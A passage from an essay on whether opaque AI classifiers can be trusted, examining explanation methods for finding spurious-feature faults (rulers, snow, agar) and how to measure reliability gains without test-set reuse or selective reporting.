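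However, this shows only that a test can justify her belief. Premise 5 of their argument is the stronger claim that people are justified in believing in a reliability gain *only if* they assess it by independent methods. A strict externalist has no reason to accept that. Suppose a team's repairs nearly always work, and the team always believes they have worked. Its beliefs come from a reliable process, so the externalist should count them as justified even if nobody tests the repairs. As Smart and colleagues point out, reliabilists do not require anyone to prove independently that a process is reliable.

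Premise 5 therefore needs further support, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026) suggest a possible source in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They point out that Durán and Formanek's theory is a hybrid, which combines an externalist central formula with a requirement that people give reasons for thinking a process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt defend this requirement on practical grounds. A police officer who sends a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory has to decide whether to believe its map of the radiation. Knowing that her belief would be justified if the map happened to be reliable does not help her, because she needs to find out whether it is reliable. The doctor faces the same problem, which seems a good enough reason to ask for tests.

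Schmidt and Blatt also think that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the wrong thing. The officer, not the robot, forms the belief about radiation, and her interpretation of the map is part of the process. If the screen reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The radiation map is designed for solid sources, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a laboratory with contaminated air. Two officers may therefore receive equally accurate outputs from the robot even though only one of them forms her beliefs reliably.

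So a test of the classifier alone doesn't measure whether the doctor can interpret its outputs. But she could learn the classifier's limits in training, without seeing an explanation of any particular output.

Patients and most users can't assess the evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want them to rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems by public standards. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model", a document that sets out a system's main components and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilists cannot avoid transparency altogether. They are asking for much less than an explanation of each output, but a construction model would presumably include a note about the rulers. If so, the history of the repair would be part of the evidence an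 expert uses to judge the classifier, as well as a cause of its improvement.

### Baron, Fan and Robertson

Someone who accepts that the doctor is justified in believing the classifier reliable could still deny that the classifier is a proper object of *trust*. Three 2025 papers in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* take up this question. In the first, *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Sam Baron argues that only notions of trust unsuited to AI require explainability. To refute him, a critic would have to show that some notion of trust both suits AI and requires explainability, whether it is a new one or one he sets aside.

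Ning Fan, who thinks opacity disqualifies a system, replied with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. The title's claim is false if trustworthiness is simply reliability, as Ferrario and Loi suppose, because the repaired classifier would make exactly as many mistakes if nobody could explain it. The claim is more plausible if, as Kästner and colleagues define the word, a system is trustworthy to someone only when she would be justified in believing that it works properly. But then someone who agrees with Fan has to say why a good test report would not justify that belief.

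Robertson, who wrote last, defended Baron's case against Fan. The strength of that case depends largely on what makes the inductive basis Baron asks for "sound". The original skin classifier had a very good record on the archive photographs, but that record was no basis for trusting it where nobody uses rulers. So perhaps we cannot know that a record is a sound basis for trust until we know what the system is responding to.

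I think this worry is real but too weak to disqualify opaque systems, because testers could have found the problem by trying photographs without rulers.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to the philosopher Koskinen that some uncertainty is inevitable even in science that humans do without AI, because induction always carries a risk of error. A record of correct outputs can support trust in an AI for the kinds of case it covers and for others that are similar in the relevant ways. The doctor should be wary of the classifier on other kinds of case, but she can still trust it in her own clinic.

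### What decision-makers owe to people

Even if the evidence is excellent and the doctor rightly believes that the classifier is reliable, it doesn't follow that she may simply act on its outputs. Durán and Jongsma themselves insist on this. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe, but they disagree about which risk to take.

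The same applies to trust, because it involves action as well as belief. If the doctor trusts the classifier, she checks it less. A reliability of 95 per cent might be ample for sorting holiday photographs but much too low for giving up second opinions on cancer. Schmidt and Blatt suggest that high stakes also raise the standard for justified *belief*, an idea called pragmatic encroachment. If you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, you may know that it will be open this Saturday when little depends on it, but perhaps not when failing to deposit a cheque would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute pragmatic encroachment, but even if it is false, the doctor needs stronger evidence when the stakes are high, which a larger or more varied test could provide.

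Doubts about the stakes and about whether the test cases resemble the clinic's are both doubts about whether she has enough evidence to rely on the classifier. Smart and colleagues raise an objection that no amount of such evidence would answer. They accept that reliability can justify believing a model's outputs, but deny that it can morally justify using them to make decisions with serious consequences for people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that gives prisoners risk scores, which officials use when deciding whether to release them. They argue that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and that somebody must be accountable for it. A prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and even an accurate rearrest rate for 10,000 prisoners does not explain why he in particular is likely to be rearrested.

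Smart and colleagues partly blame the model's opacity for this, but a simple table of points that everyone could read would not let the prisoner add anything either. He needs a person who will hear him and can change the decision. They propose a remedy of this kind, a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the model. An explanation might help him use those procedures, for instance by showing that a wrongly recorded conviction had raised his score. It would then be useful to him even if nobody learned anything new from it about the program's overall reliability.

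Babic and colleagues go further and argue that a model can be justifiable without being explainable. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection. That explains his action but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other people at risk. Methods such as LIME are meant to give something like a motivating reason for a model's output, but Babic and colleagues think they usually fail. Even when they succeed, a patient low in the queue for a kidney is still owed a moral argument for putting others ahead of him, which might appeal to how badly they need a kidney or how likely their transplants are to succeed.

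Babic and colleagues say in their abstract that a justifiable model can be trusted even if it cannot be explained. In the paper itself, they more carefully require the model to be "reliable and justifiable". The second version must be right, because good principles for ranking patients for an operation are of little use if the model misjudges who would survive it.

They may still underestimate how much a justification can depend on explanations. They say that we may want race never to enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. Checking whether a model obeys that rule requires finding out what influences its outputs, and the pattern of who receives a kidney may not show this. They also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair program that lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. The example correctly shows that understanding a system does not always lead to trust,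 since anyone who learned of the rule would trust the program less. But if the program were opaque, a hospital might never think to compare drivers of red sports cars with other patients, and it would go on defending a queue that it could not justify.

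## Using explanations to find and repair a fault

Nobody would think to look for a fault like the rule about red sports cars. Researchers hope that explanation methods will reveal such faults. Even if developers can verify a repair without explanations, as Ferrario and Loi argue, they may still need explanations to find the fault. Several experiments provide evidence on whether they do.

### The procedure

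To debug a system with explanations, developers collect some, form a hypothesis about the fault, confirm it by changing the suspected feature, repair the system, and retest it. In the ruler case, the company made the repair based on the heat map alone, without confirming that the classifier relied on rulers.

Before collecting explanations, developers have to choose which outputs to explain. They should include correct outputs as well as known errors, because a classifier that detects rulers makes few errors on the archive photographs. Nobody can study thousands of heat maps, so *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, proposes an algorithm for picking a few cases. It selects cases whose explanations together cover the features that matter most often, and it avoids near-duplicates. A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If 2 photographs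 in 100 contain a coloured sticker that affects the classifier's output, a random 20 will include no sticker about two times in three.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the output, but not which feature of that part. If the bright patch lies on a ruler, the classifier may be responding to the printed markings, the white plastic or the straight edge. If it responds to straight edges, it will also respond to dressings, so removing the rulers won't fix the fault. Developers also need someone who knows the subject. A dermatologist can say at once that a ruler is not a sign of disease, but she may be unsure about a bright patch on the skin around a lesion. Developers who misinterpret a heat map usually won't notice, because their interpretation will seem plausible.

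To confirm the hypothesis, they can paint the rulers out of some photographs and paste rulers into others. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that suits this purpose. For the skin classifier it would be

P(classifier says "cancerous" after we add a ruler | photograph has no ruler and classifier says "harmless").

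If the developers paste rulers into 200 photographs that the classifier calls harmless, and it then calls 180 of them cancerous, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for some planted feature, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. A low score suggests that the hypothesis is wrong, though the pasted rulers may just look unlike real ones. The pasting itself could cause a high score, so the developers should also try pasting in a blank strip of skin. Once they suspect rulers, they can run these tests without an explanation method.

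The developers can then repair the data, the training objective or an internal component. The simplest repair to the data is to crop the rulers out. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes another, which is to add counterexamples, copies of training images with the same label but with the irrelevant part changed. The researchers tested this on small pictures of clothes in which they had planted misleading pixels. Without counterexamples, a network classified 97 per cent of the training pictures correctly but only 48 per cent of the test pictures. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised test accuracy to 82 per cent, and adding three raised it to 85 per cent. They simulated an annotator who always knew which pixels were irrelevant, so real annotators might do worse.

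A repair to the training objective changes what the network learns to minimise. Normally this is mostly a measure of how wrong its answers are. Schramowski and colleagues add a penalty for relying on regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant, so that the network minimises

error in the answers + λ × (sensitivity to irrelevant regions)² + a term that keeps the network's weights small.

If λ is too small, the network can keep using the rulers, but if it is too large, the penalty may make the network much less accurate.

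Developers who have found artificial neurons that respond to rulers could also switch those neurons off, without retraining the model. This fails if other neurons carry the same information, and it damages the model if the neurons switched off also help to detect the border of a lesion.

The classifier's score on the archive will probably fall after the repair, because rulers accompanied cancer there. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the repair failed, and an unchanged score may mean that the classifier still relies on rulers or on something that tends to appear with them. To measure the difference the repair made, the developers need enough photographs in which rulers and cancer do not go together.

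### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

In the best-known demonstration that explanations can reveal a fault, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labeled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

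"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) tests explanations on a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

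That is a large change, but the study had no control group. The students had just been asked how the classifier worked, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look at the photographs, even without explanations. Nearly half had already worked out the snow's role from two mistakes. The fault was also easy to find, because both mistakes pointed to the same conspicuous feature.

The book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later experiment on huskies and wolves that did have a control group. Participants learned to predict a model's answers. The control group saw maps computed from the photograph alone, without using the model, in case people try harder when given any map. Participants who saw real feature attributions predicted the answers better than the control group, whichever attribution method they saw. So the attributions did convey something about the model, although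 predicting a model's answers is only part of debugging it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people repaired a classifier. It sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it relied heavily on message headers and authors' names. To test it elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of the messages held out for testing but only 57.3 per cent of the web pages. The researchers then made a version with many of the unhelpful words removed by hand, which scored 88.6 per cent on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone comparing only the scores on the messages would have chosen the original, which did worse on the web pages.

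The researchers then asked crowd workers, who were not experts in machine learning, to improve the original classifier. Each worker looked at explanations for ten messages and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The first ten workers each produced a new classifier, five more workers revised each of those, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per final classifier. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about these pages.

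This is good evidence that explanations can lead to a real repair with little effort, but weaker evidence that the repair required them. The web pages had already shown, without any explanations, that something was wrong. The workers identified the words responsible, but people who only read the messages might also have picked out the headers and names, and the experiment did not include such a group.

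### A repair to a plant-disease classifier

Schramowski and colleagues repaired an unintended fault in a network that classified images of sugar beet leaves as healthy or infected with a fungus, *Cercospora beticola*. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many wavelengths of light instead of the usual three. The network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves) of 99 per cent. This seemed too high, because the task is hard and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

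Heat maps suggested that the network was relying on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the pieces of leaf. For infected samples, the maps were brightest over the agar even when the leaf had obvious spots. The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis, and the team retrained the network with a penalty for relying on it.

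After the repair, balanced accuracy on the usual test fell from 99 to 95 per cent. The researchers had no test images free of the misleading agar, so they made some by replacing the background in existing ones. When they filled it with the average colour of the background in the training images, the original network scored 81 per cent and the repaired one 87. When they used the average colour of the whole images, the original scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the repaired one 82. Because the gain was 6 points with one colour and 32 with the other, it is hard to say how much more reliable the repaired network would be on leaves in a field.

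After the repair, the heat maps were bright only over the leaf, and often over the disease spots themselves. The scores on the altered images are better evidence that the repair worked. The penalty acts on the same internal signals used to compute the heat maps, so training would tend to darken the background of the maps whether or not the repair worked. Each cell in the network's last layers can also draw on a wide area of the image, so cells over the leaf could still carry information about the agar.

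Two of the team's other repairs had less clear results. With ordinary colour images of the leaves, no setting of the penalty that they tried made the network ignore the background completely, although its accuracy fell only from 89 to 87 per cent. In a set of everyday photographs, a classifier had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the bottom left corner. Retraining removed the tag from the heat maps but lowered test accuracy from 78 to 73 per cent. Without a test on horses that have no tag, we can't tell whether the classifier became more reliable anywhere.

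The team could probably have found the agar without heat maps. They became suspicious because of the accuracy, not because of an explanation. The images showed little besides leaf and agar, so a biologist who shared the suspicion could have measured the agar or swapped the background straight away. The heat maps removed the need to guess, which may have helped only modestly here. They would help more with a crowded photograph containing dozens of possible causes.

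### Experiments with planted faults

Success stories don't show how often explanations fail to reveal a fault, because developers who miss one have nothing to report. Researchers can instead plant faults and check whether anyone finds them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault. In one test they put every bird in the training photographs against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown pictures with no animal in them, the resulting network could still tell sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time. Feature attributions revealed this fault by putting a lot of weight on the background. They were much less useful when the researchers gave the wrong label to 10 per cent of the training photographs. The heat map for a mislabelled photograph looked much the same as the one from a network that had learned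 the correct label, so a developer could not have used it to find the bad labels.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They rejected models trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because the predictions were wrong. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3 with three attribution methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. In their abstract, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. That seems too harsh for the background fault, since two of the three medians were two points lower than for the sound model, and most participants noticed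 that the heat maps were bright in unexpected places, although some still recommended the model.

Unlike the researchers in these tests, who planted the faults themselves, a developer usually doesn't know what fault to look for. In their 2022 study, they imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner. They trained models to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The heat maps usually highlighted the tag or stripes when the researchers knew about them and used images that contained them. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

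On images without the tag, the heat maps gave no clear warning either. A faulty model's maps did often differ from a sound model's. For three of the four methods, their similarity on the hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But a developer seldom has a sound copy of the model for comparison, and no heat map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

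They also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "hospital tag". It produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but the user has to think of the concept first. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an output, which could reveal the fault if the user happened to choose an input containing the tag.

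In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for six problems in a dataset about people's incomes and a model trained on it. Each participant had one of two tools. One was SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the features. The other used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so charts of the contributions show exactly what the model does. To create one of the problems, the researchers had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes. This made predicted income jump at that age, which the charts showed.

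Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any confusion or suspicion they expressed. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The average overstates how much the tools helped, because the two problems that participants noticed most often hardly required a tool. Ten participants realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve it. Participants noticed the other four problems 11 times out of a possible 44.

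In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers showed some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others and no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data or the model. So a developer can miss a fault even when given an accurate explanation of it, and can fail to question an explanation that makes no sense.

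### Debugging without explanations

To find out whether explanations are replaceable in practice, we need to know what faults people find without them. Of the fault-finding studies above, only Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study had a group that saw predictions without explanations. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible misleading features. Participants again rated how likely they were to recommend a model, and the medians were as follows.

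| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been warned, since no group clearly rejected the faulty models. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep a bad model off the market, but the question here is whether explanations add anything to predictions, and the table suggests that they add a little. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated sound and faulty models the same, while those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty models a point lower than the sound ones. The influential training examples made people doubt both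 kinds of model equally. The same one-point differences appeared among people who had been warned. These ratings are medians on a five-point scale, which is a crude measure, and even with a warning only the people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

The comparison is also unfair to debugging without explanations, because participants in the control group could only look at predictions. A developer can also sort a model's errors by hospital or camera, read through the training data, edit photographs, or collect new ones. These checks would soon have found some of the planted faults. Counting the ages in Kaur and colleagues' dataset would have shown a suspicious number of 38-year-olds, and testing on knee X-rays from another hospital could have revealed that a model relied on a tag. For wrong labels, the predictions were already a better guide than the heat maps.

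A fair test would give two teams the same faulty model and the same amount of time, and let only one use explanation methods. None of these studies did that, but they suggest that explanations are hardest to replace when a fault causes errors only in places from which the developers have no data. If a fault also causes errors in data they have, they can find it by studying those errors. Otherwise, a heat map may be the first sign of trouble. The original skin classifier had a fault of this kind, because rulers appeared with cancer throughout the archive. Its developers could still have found it by changing each thing in the photographs in turn, but they would have had to think of rulers, hair, pen marks, lighting and much else.

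So even a fault like this one can be found without explanations, but that could take a lot of work. Explanations help least with faults like the blurred background, which doesn't stand out in a heat map and may not be recognised as a fault.

All these experiments used tables of data, short texts or images, and models that are small by today's standards. Language models may be different, because a developer can also ask them questions. If a model answered truthfully about what influenced its outputs, its answers might often replace other explanation methods. But the training that caused the fault may also have affected the answers, in which case the developer would need another way to check them.

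### Repairs prompted by wrong explanations

An unfaithful explanation can still lead to a successful repair. Suppose a method produces heat maps that are bright over any sharp, conspicuous object, whatever the model is doing. A developer applies it to the skin classifier and sees that the heat map is bright over a ruler. She pastes rulers into other photographs, finds that the outputs change, and removes the fault. The heat map would have looked the same if the classifier had ignored rulers, so it gave her no information about the classifier and led her to the fault by luck.

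Something like this may happen with real methods. Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation in both of their studies. In the earlier study, its heat maps barely changed when the researchers reset the upper layers of a network to random values, so the maps can't have depended much on what those layers had learned. Yet in the later study, it was the best of four methods at highlighting a planted hospital tag, and also the most likely to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it.

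In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) makes a similar point about medical research. If an explanation of a good skin cancer model points to a feature nobody had connected with the disease, researchers can test the idea, even if the explanation doesn't perfectly match the model's features. He calls such an algorithm a "hypothesis generator". Developers can use explanations the same way in debugging, provided they test the hypothesis. If they skip that step, as the company in the ruler case did, an unfaithful heat map could lead them to remove something harmless and leave the real fault in place.

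Checking a suspected fault protects developers from false leads, but not from faults that the explanations fail to show. If the heat maps had not highlighted the rulers, nobody would have tested the classifier by pasting rulers into images. Faithful methods should therefore find more faults in the long run. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) gives this some support. It planted a misleading feature in an image classifier and judged the explanation method that did better in its faithfulness tests to be more promising for finding that feature. Unfaithful methods sometimes find a fault by luck, so one successful repair is poor evidence that the method behind it is faithful. Developers who credit their heat maps with finding the rulers may be too quick to trust the next one that shows no fault.

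## Measuring the reliability gain independently

The company has removed the rulers and retrained the skin classifier, and now needs to find out whether the new version is more reliable. Ferrario and Loi think developers have to measure the gain with methods that are justified "on independent epistemic grounds", meaning grounds independent of explainability. But a test that doesn't use explanations can still exaggerate the gain if the developers have already used the test data, or if someone with a stake in the result decides what to report.

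### Calculating the gain

Suppose the clinic's testing office obtains photographs of 200 biopsy-confirmed melanomas from a hospital that had no part in the company's work. It runs both versions of the classifier on all of them.

| | Repaired version finds it | Repaired version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Old version misses it | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

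The old version finds 70 per cent of the 200 melanomas and the repaired version finds 84 per cent, a gain of 14 percentage points. We can also calculate the gain from the melanomas on which the versions disagree. The repaired version finds 36 that the old version misses and misses 8 that the old version finds, so the gain is (36 − 8)/200 = 0.14.

Another 200 melanomas would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates how much the gain would typically vary between samples of this size:

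√(36 + 8 − (36 − 8)²/200) / 200 = √40.08 / 200 ≈ 0.032

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 8 to 20 points. If the office had tested the two versions on different sets of 200 melanomas, the same percentages would have given a wider interval, from about 6 to 22 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

The office also has to count false alarms on harmless lesions, since a classifier that called every lesion cancerous would find every melanoma. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless lesions and the repaired version flags 25 per cent. In a general practice where 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the repaired version would find 7 more melanomas but raise about 140 more false alarms. Reliability over all lesions would fall from 89 to about 75 per cent.

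Real devices make trade-offs of this kind. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, tested an algorithm at a threshold chosen beforehand to catch 95 per cent of melanomas. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, it caught 96.8 per cent of the 95 melanomas in the study but cleared only 37.4 per cent of the other 508 lesions. DermaSensor, a device that American regulators authorised in 2024 for primary care doctors, found 95.5 per cent of cancers in its main trial. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that it cleared only 20.7 to 32.5 per cent of harmless lesions. Doctors had already found the lesions in both studies suspicious, so the false alarm rates might differ for ordinary moles.

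If the false alarms are acceptable, the doctor has good reason to believe that the repair worked, and the calculation doesn't depend on how the company found the fault. If a developer had cropped out the rulers on a hunch, without ever seeing a heat map, the repaired classifier would be the same. The office would count the same 36 new finds and 8 new misses, which would support the same belief about the gain. Ferrario and Loi's claim that explanations contribute only indirectly is most persuasive here.

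### Data the developers have already used

The office used photographs that the company had never seen. Testing the repair on photographs the company had used in debugging would probably have given too favourable a result. Grote, Genin and Sullivan warn in *Reliability in Machine Learning* against using the same data both to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy. They conclude that developers can use a test set only once, because a model they choose after seeing its test score may owe part of that score to luck.

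For example, suppose the company tries 20 repairs, none of which helps, so every version would still find 70 per cent of melanomas in the long run. On a test of 200 melanomas, chance will typically move each score about 3 points away from 70 per cent. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 76 per cent on average, and the company would report a gain of 6 points from a useless repair.

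The effect can be larger when developers use test results to build a model as well as to choose one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random measurements for each case and assigned its label at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time in the long run. They then selected measurements that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training and the test data, and combined the 500 best. The resulting classifier scored over 63 per cent on the test data. Each check of a measurement against the test data had fitted the classifier a little more closely to chance patterns in that sample, even though such checks look like a sensible precaution.

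*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how large the error in test scores can be when k models are evaluated on the same n test cases. If developers choose the models without looking at the test data, the error can be on the order of √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to build later models, it can be as large as √(k/n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 would therefore require three times as many test cases to keep the first error the same, but a hundred times as many for the second.

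In practice, reusing a test set often does less harm than this. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models' scores on two popular collections of labelled images with their scores on newly collected test sets. Models were less accurate on the new images, but each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. So after years of reuse, a higher score still indicated a better model, although reuse might have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* suggests this is because competing models make many of the same mistakes, so the model with the highest score is less likely to have been chosen by luck.

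The company's 20 repairs would also resemble one another, so the false gain would probably be less than 6 points. But I still don't think it's safe to reuse the 200 melanomas. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so chance affects its scores much less. The doctor also needs to know how many melanomas the classifier will miss, not just which version is better.

The simplest remedy is to use new photographs for the final test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one only for development after its round of testing. Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse a test set safely, by giving developers access to it only through an algorithm. If a result on the training data roughly holds on the test data, the algorithm only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns the test result with random noise added. This way, the developers learn too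 little about individual test cases to fit a model to them.

### Judging the repair by its explanations

The company might instead point to new heat maps that are bright over the lesion and dark over the ruler. This is weak evidence for the same reason as with the sugar beet network, where training could have darkened the background of the heat maps whether or not the repair worked. The heat maps also don't show how many melanomas the classifier finds, so they cannot replace the figures in the table.

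An explanation method can also distort a test that counts correct outputs. Suppose the office tests only photographs in which the old heat maps highlighted a ruler, and finds a gain of 40 points. If only a quarter of the clinic's photographs are of this kind, and the repair makes no difference to the rest, the gain at the clinic is 10 points. Or suppose the office reviews the 32 melanomas that the repaired version missed and excludes 12 as "unclear" because the heat maps highlight the right part of the photograph. The repaired version would then appear to find 89 per cent of melanomas (168 of 188) instead of 84 per cent (168 of 200).

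Explanations can still suggest what to test without making the test less independent. If a heat map leads the office to collect photographs with and without rulers, the test is sound as long as biopsies determine which outputs are correct and the office reports which kinds of photograph it used. For the purposes of Ferrario and Loi's argument, a test is independent if we could trust its result even if the heat maps turned out to be nonsense.

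### People with a stake in the result

Suppose the company tests the repaired classifier at five hospitals, using 200 new melanomas at each, and sends the doctor only the best result. If the true gain is 14 points everywhere, the best of the five results will show a gain of about 18 points on average. The company has used fresh data and no explanations, and has reported the result accurately, but the doctor will still overestimate the gain.

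Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers, had a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also found that companies with more data from the leaderboard could train their models to do well on it. In one experiment, raising the proportion of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

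Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake as well. They disclose this, and they recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private versions. This rule would also apply to Cohere, and it would have prevented the problem with the five hospitals.

Publishing every score matters because outsiders can't easily correct for results they never see. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden attempts a company could have made without invalidating its published lead. That number depends on how similar the attempts were. In the scenarios they consider, picking the best of 27 related versions raises the lead a company needs by as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent versions.

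They also examined 394 claims from a different leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even without any hidden attempts. The gain in the ruler case is much more secure, although its size could still be exaggerated. The gain is about 4.4 standard errors above zero, and the best of 27 independent attempts would need only about 2.9 to count as a real improvement by the usual 5 per cent standard.

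An outside auditor can prevent most of this by keeping the test photographs, setting the pass mark in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. But an auditor who sees only the finished classifier may never hear about the company's own failed tests. One who works inside the company could see them, and could check that the version on test is the one the company sells. Such an auditor may come to depend on the company for access, and perhaps for pay, so the arrangement is much more reassuring if the company can't dismiss the auditor or veto the report.

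### Other hospitals

The office's photographs came from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. Medical researchers call testing on such data external validation. In internal validation, the test cases are new to the system but come from the same dataset as the training cases, so they usually share its patients, equipment and habits. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning studies that did both, which found that most models did worse on the external data. In almost a quarter of the studies, performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

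A single summary figure, such as the share of positive cases found, can hide where a system got worse. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a network that found 85 per cent of positive cases in internal tests and 86 per cent in a group of older trauma patients. But the share of negative cases it correctly cleared fell from 94 to 70 per cent, so false alarms among negative cases were five times as common in the older group.

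Not every system loses accuracy on external data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists one model whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 96.4 to 98.2 per cent at another hospital. It also lists a speech-based model whose score fell from 0.98 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reports that in three studies of melanoma of the eye, external results were about as good as internal ones or better. Because it is hard to predict which systems will keep their accuracy, there is good reason to test each one.

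Published external tests may also overstate how well AI systems perform in general. Only 18.8 per cent of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* included an external test, and the review suggests that teams with better systems may be keener to run them.

The gain from a repair can vary between hospitals. Removing the rulers should help most where doctors rarely use them, while the old classifier might still do better where rulers are as strongly associated with melanoma as they were in the archive. So the 14-point gain is evidence about the doctor's clinic only to the extent that her colleagues photograph lesions in much the same way as the hospital that supplied the test.

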